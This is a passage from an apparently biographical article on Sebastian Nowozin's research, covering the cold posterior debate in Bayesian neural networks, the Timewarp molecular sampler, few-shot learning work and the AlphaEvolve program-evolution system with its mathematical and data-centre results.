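- On small networks, they compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that corrects its own errors. They generated the data from the model itself, so that T = 1 had to be best, and both samplers agreed that it was.
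- They estimated what averaging infinitely many networks would achieve at T = 1 on CIFAR-10. The cross-entropy would fall only from about 0.36 to 0.34, which was not enough to match the cold posteriors.

They concluded that the sampling was accurate enough and that the prior was probably at least part of the problem. They also found that cold posteriors were already common in the literature, sometimes by accident, in one case because of a programming mistake.

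### The dispute over the cause

#### Data augmentation

For CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues had trained their networks on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, a standard technique called data augmentation. Augmentation is hard to fit into Bayes' rule because the copies carry some extra information but are not independent examples. Counting each image only once gives the data too little weight, and a lower temperature can make up for that.

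They had tested this explanation themselves by removing augmentation and a second technique, batch normalisation. The best cold posterior then reached 87.8% accuracy, against 87.1% at T = 1, with practically the same cross-entropy. They called the result slightly inconclusive but maintained that the effect remained, although most of it had disappeared.

Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this when they ran Wenzel's code without data augmentation and the effect disappeared. They also applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to full-sized networks, using 512 of Google's AI chips. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. At T = 1, their Bayesian networks did better than both ordinarily trained networks and ensembles on data similar to the training set.

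Augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect, because the IMDB experiment did not use any. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood there too, but they had changed both the sampler and the prior variance, which was 1/40 instead of Wenzel's 1. Either change could explain the difference. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) later tested the same network and found a strong effect with Gaussian approximations of the posterior but a very mild one with sampling methods, which suggests that the effect depends on the quality of the approximation. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro and colleagues looked for a more principled way to include augmentation in the model, but the effect persisted.

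#### Curated labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributed the cold posterior effect to the way researchers build datasets. Suppose an image enters a dataset only if S people independently give it the same label. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, the probability that three people all choose "cat" is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The correct likelihood is therefore the usual one raised to the power S, which has the same effect as applying a temperature of 1/S to the usual likelihood.

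Aitchison tested this on galaxy images that about 50 people had each classified. Cooling helped much more on the images with the strongest agreement than on a random selection. The error changed by a factor of about three on the first set and by about 20% on the second. Aitchison also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with some 50 human labels each, and using all the labels almost removed the benefit of cooling. That fits the theory, but 50 labels per image also give the data more weight, which would counter any cause that gives the data too little.

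Nowozin co-wrote a follow-up, *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021), which found little support for curation as the cause in real datasets. Without data augmentation, the researchers found no effect on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, although people had curated both. When they simulated the labellers with neural networks, curation did produce the effect, but only if they also curated the test data.

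#### Poor priors

The usual prior treats every weight as an independent draw from a bell curve. Wenzel and colleagues drew random image classifiers from this prior and found that a typical one put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image, which is an unrealistic assumption about photographs. Changing the width of the bell curve did not remove this effect, and in a separate test on simpler networks, the effect grew with the network's size.

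Noci and colleagues tested the prior by changing the amount of data. The energy U contains one term for each training example but only one for the prior, so the prior matters more when there are fewer examples. They trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096, without augmentation. Cooling helped more as the subsets got smaller. This is the best evidence against the prior, and curation cannot explain it, since a random subset is just as curated as the whole. They concluded that the effect has several causes and no simple fix. With this paper Nowozin, the fourth of five authors, revised the 2020 study, whose main result on CIFAR-10 had turned out to depend on augmentation.

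#### Misspecification

Augmentation, curation and poor priors can all create a mismatch between a model and its data. Noci and colleagues cited an especially clear example from Adlam and others, who had used a model whose posterior has an exact formula. Cooling improved the model's predictions when it assumed more noise than the data contained. Inaccurate sampling could not explain the improvement, because the exact formula made sampling unnecessary.

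### What later work found

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, narrowed this explanation by proving that misspecification leads to the effect only when the Bayes posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data too loosely. Zhang also showed that a tempered posterior is the ordinary Bayes posterior of a different model, with another likelihood and prior, so choosing a temperature is a way of choosing a model.

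If so, a better model should not need cooling. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) built a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, because standard image sets contain few labelling errors. Without cooling (T = 1), the posterior under this prior nearly matched a cold posterior on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. Widening the usual bell-curve prior had almost no effect on the posterior's confidence, which helps explain why Wenzel and colleagues had not fixed the problem that way.

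The effect also depends on the amount of data. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, showed that tempering the likelihood can help in small samples but hardly changes predictions in moderate or large ones. Their result requires enough data for the posterior to concentrate, and networks with more weights than training examples often don't have that much. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learned simple video games by trial and error, with little data at first, scored higher at lower temperatures.

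Cooling can help even when the model is correct, if the approximation of the posterior is crude. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with a common approximation that treats the weights as independent. Suppose a model has two inputs that are always equal in the training data. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. With a prior variance of 1 and a moderate amount of data, the exact variance of a prediction might be 0.095 at the familiar input (1, 1) and 2 at the unfamiliar input (1, −1). The approximation gives 0.18 for both. A temperature of about 0.5 corrects the first value, but correcting the second takes a temperature of 11. Odgers and colleagues proved that the approximation is on average too uncertain on inputs like the training data, and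 found that temperatures above 1 work better on unfamiliar ones. This explains why cooling is so common with variational methods, but not the 2020 results, which Wenzel and colleagues obtained by sampling.

In *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) examined the same kind of approximation in very wide linear networks, where it does not depend on the data. They lowered the temperature of the likelihood as the width M grew. A temperature proportional to 1/√M can restore the correct average prediction, and one proportional to 1/M can restore the correct uncertainty, but no schedule of this type restores both.

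## Microsoft again, then Google DeepMind: machine learning for science

The cold posterior studies depended on drawing samples from a distribution defined by an energy. Nowozin returned to Microsoft Research Cambridge in 2020, where he led the Machine Intelligence research theme and worked on the same sampling problem for molecules. In *Timewarp*, Klein, Foong and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to simulate molecules in much larger steps than usual. Nowozin was the sixth of eight authors, and four others shared first authorship. The paper appeared after he had left for Google DeepMind, but according to a note on it, he did the work at Microsoft.

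### Simulating molecules in larger steps

A molecule constantly changes shape. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement x of its atoms follows the Boltzmann distribution:

μ(x) ∝ exp(−U(x)/(k_B T))

where U is the potential energy and k_B is a physical constant. The random fields of Nowozin's thesis have the same form. Chemists need samples from this distribution to calculate, for example, how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

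The standard method, molecular dynamics, computes the forces on the atoms and updates their positions in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). Longer steps make the simulation unstable. But many biological molecules stay near one shape for milliseconds before switching to another, so a simulation may need about 10^12 steps to show a single switch.

Timewarp's network jumps ahead by 100,000 to a million femtoseconds in one step. Klein and colleagues trained it on pairs of snapshots from ordinary simulations, so it learned where the atoms are likely to be after that time. The network is a normalising flow, which turns random numbers into atom positions through a reversible calculation. Because the calculation is reversible, the program can compute how probable any proposed arrangement is, which is impractical with a GAN.

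It needs that probability to correct the network's errors. A Metropolis–Hastings test accepts each proposal with probability

α(X, X′) = min(1, [μ(X′) p(X | X′)] / [μ(X) p(X′ | X)])

Here X is the current state, X′ is the proposed one, and p(X′ | X) is the network's probability of proposing X′ from X. If the test rejects the proposal, the molecule stays in its current state, and the program counts that state again. In the full method, each state also includes auxiliary random numbers, which make the network more flexible. μ then covers these numbers too, and the program discards them at the end.

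Suppose a molecule has only two shapes, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. When the molecule is in A, the network proposes B 60% of the time, and when it is in B, the network proposes A 30% of the time. Without a correction, the molecule would spend two thirds of its time in B.

- From A to B, the acceptance probability is (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.125.
- From B to A, the ratio is 8, so the program always accepts.
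- Once the shapes have the right probabilities, moves from A to B make up 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.125 = 6% of steps, and moves from B to A make up 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

The two flows cancel, so the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one appears in both μ(X′) and μ(X) and drops out, so nobody has to compute it. A poor network slows the method but does not bias the result, provided the simulation runs long enough.

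Klein and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to get more proposals accepted. A network could achieve this by always proposing the current state, so they kept the original training objective and added a reward for varied proposals. Acceptance rates stayed around 1% or lower, but one accepted jump covers as much time as at least 100,000 ordinary steps, and the program can test a batch of proposals at once, which partly makes up for the low rate.

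### How much faster Timewarp is

Successive states of a simulation resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may contain only as much information as 10 independent samples. Klein and colleagues compared methods by how many effectively independent samples they produced per second, based on the molecule's slowest changes of shape. They tested peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and simulated the surrounding water only indirectly. They also tried a faster exploration mode that skips the Metropolis–Hastings test and accepts any proposal that does not raise the energy too much.

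| Molecules | Speed-up with the test | Speed-up in exploration mode |
|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide (22 atoms, also used for training) | about 7 | – |
| 100 new peptides of two amino acids | about 5 (median) | about 600 (median) |
| New peptides of four amino acids | none for most | about 50 (median) |

The results for peptides of two amino acids show that the network can apply what it has learned to new molecules. With the test, it found all the stable shapes of these peptides, with a 33-fold speed-up for one of them. No earlier machine learning method that modelled every atom had been faster than ordinary simulation on new peptides.

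Peptides of four amino acids were much harder. There are 160,000 of them, and the training set contained about 1%. With the test, Timewarp was faster than ordinary simulation on only about a third of the new peptides. For 10 of them it missed stable shapes that ordinary simulation had found, and its estimates in those regions were poor. The test guarantees the right distribution only over a long enough run, and these runs were too short. Ordinary simulation has the same weakness, and for 8 peptides it missed shapes that Timewarp found.

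Exploration mode lacks the guarantee, but it gets the relative probabilities of the shapes roughly right. Klein and colleagues recommend it mainly for checking whether a simulation has failed to reach a shape. They ran short ordinary simulations around the new shapes to confirm that they were not artifacts of the network. The figure of 600 is somewhat inflated, because they ran 100 simulations per peptide and measured one that had reached every shape.

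The speed-ups also leave out the time spent training the network, which is worthwhile only if the network is then used for many molecules. Klein and colleagues left larger molecules to future work, and typical proteins have hundreds of amino acids. They also noted that Timewarp is hard to apply to chemical reactions, because it produces few samples of the brief states between stable shapes.

### Few-shot learning, glass and light pipes

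Nowozin also continued to collaborate with Richard Turner's group at the University of Cambridge on few-shot learning, in which a model learns to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. ML Anthology's list of his papers includes three from these years: *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021), *Contextual Squeeze-and-Excitation for Efficient Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022) and *FiT* (2023). All three are about adapting a model to a new task more efficiently. FiT, for example, changes only a small number of the model's parameters, which suits personal devices. It appeared as a preprint in June 2022, shortly before he left Microsoft, and at a conference the following year.

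Project Silica, one of two other projects that concerned hardware, stores archival data in glass. Nowozin co-wrote a paper on glass storage in 2018. dblp lists the main system paper in 2023 and a journal version in 2025, both after he left. Each lists more than 50 authors alphabetically, so his position doesn't indicate his role.

*Efficient data transport over multimode light-pipes with Megapixel images* (2023) sends data as images through a light pipe, a transparent guide that scrambles them on the way. The researchers modelled the pipe's physics in a form that a computer can differentiate, so they could train the model together with a neural network to recover the data. This paper also came out after he had left.

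### How AlphaEvolve works

Nowozin told the Tübingen AI Center that he has focused on applying AI to the natural sciences since joining Google DeepMind. In dblp's list as it stood in September 2025, his only paper from DeepMind is the one on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses large language models to improve computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop:

1. A user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
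2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, adds some other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes, usually as passages of code to replace. In 2025 this was either Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many ideas quickly, or Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and runs the evaluator. Easy tests come first, so that bad programs fail before they use much computing time.
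5. The new program enters the database with its scores, and promising programs become the starting points for later rounds.

The database also keeps some programs that are not the best overall but differ from the best ones, because a search that only refines the current best program can get stuck. The evaluator guards against the language model's mistakes by giving low scores to changes that don't work.

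AlphaEvolve extends DeepMind's earlier FunSearch, which evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, and thousands of proposals are often enough. To test whether the evolutionary loop matters, Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time. The results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and sphere packing.

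### Results in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, which works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice, on 2-by-2 blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49.

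Methods of this kind can multiply large matrices by treating blocks as single numbers, and the saving compounds with each level of blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of the new method take about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Some older methods also used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they do not work on blocks. The new method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and a complex multiplication takes about as much work as three or four real ones. The method is therefore a mathematical advance, but it is not a faster way to multiply a single pair of real 4-by-4 matrices.

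AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by improving a standard optimisation program that searches for such methods. The changes took 15 rounds of mutation and included random noise to help the search explore and a penalty on numbers that were not whole or half. The evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half before checking a solution, so that an approximate answer could not pass as exact.

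The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In a plane, six circles fit around one. The maximum in 11 dimensions is unknown, but the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A proposed arrangement is easy to check because, for spheres of radius 1, each outer sphere's centre must be at distance 2 from the central sphere's centre and at least 2 from every other outer centre.

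| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4×4 complex matrices (lower is better) | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 4×5 and a 5×6 matrix (lower is better) | 93 | 90 |
| Multiplications for two 3×3 matrices (lower is better) | 23 | 23 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

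These were the records as of May 2025. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. Many of the gains were tiny, as in the last row of the table, but they came from one general method that started from simple or random constructions. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

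### Results at Google

Google's data centres must constantly decide which machine should run which job. A machine that has used up its memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, so that capacity is stranded. An early version of AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes. On a machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 20 processors and 20 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8 and the score is −5.25. The first machine scores higher because the job would leave the second with 16 free processors but only 4 gigabytes of free memory.

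In a simulator running recent workloads that the search had not used, the formula did better than the rule then in production. Google then introduced it across its data centres, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, although it comes from Google's own measurements. AlphaEvolve also achieved an average speedup of 23% in a routine used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

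### The need for an evaluator

Novikov and colleagues say the main limitation is the need for an automated evaluator. A computer can count multiplications or measure distances between spheres, but many questions in the natural sciences require laboratory experiments that nobody can fully simulate or automate. They therefore concentrated on mathematics and computing, so the paper gives little idea of what Nowozin's own work on the natural sciences involves.

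Writing a good evaluator can also be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions. They often discovered what they needed to ask for only after seeing early results. The researchers built an interactive interface to help with this process.

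*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code that runs on Google's AI chips and computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up on AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, researchers have also used it to establish new limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

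Developers outside Google have published open-source systems of the same kind, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Its developers ran it against OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on equal budgets, but they had only published scores for AlphaEvolve. The comparison with AlphaEvolve therefore shows that outsiders can reach similar results, but it doesn't show which system searches more efficiently.

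### Nowozin's part in AlphaEvolve

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Nowozin, Alex Davies and Pushmeet Kohli "advised and enabled multiple strands of this work". Alexander Novikov and Matej Balog designed and built the first version, and Novikov and Marvin Eisenberger developed the final one. Kohli also supervised the research programme. The statement does not link Nowozin to any particular result, so it gives no basis for crediting him individually with the matrix method or the data centre formula.

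He had worked with several of the team before. During his first period at Microsoft, he co-wrote *DeepCoder* (2017), a paper on a system that learned to write short programs, with Balog as first author. He had co-written papers with Kohli since at least early 2011 and with M. Pawan Kumar since 2015.

### Public statements

Nowozin told the Tübingen AI Center that he remembers the institute's wide interdisciplinary discussions as a model of exciting research, and that he has tried to pass on that excitement to the people he works with. On his homepage, he lists using AI to advance science first among his current interests, followed by methods for estimating uncertainty.

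He also wrote a post for Microsoft Research titled "Will machines one day be as creative as humans?". In 2018 he gave an invited talk at *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*, a workshop at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS).

Google DeepMind published essays in November 2024 and July 2026 that thank him for his insights. They do not attribute their views to him, so they are not evidence of his opinions. Neither his homepage nor the Tübingen profile includes a position on AI risk, alignment or regulation, but this does not indicate a view either way.
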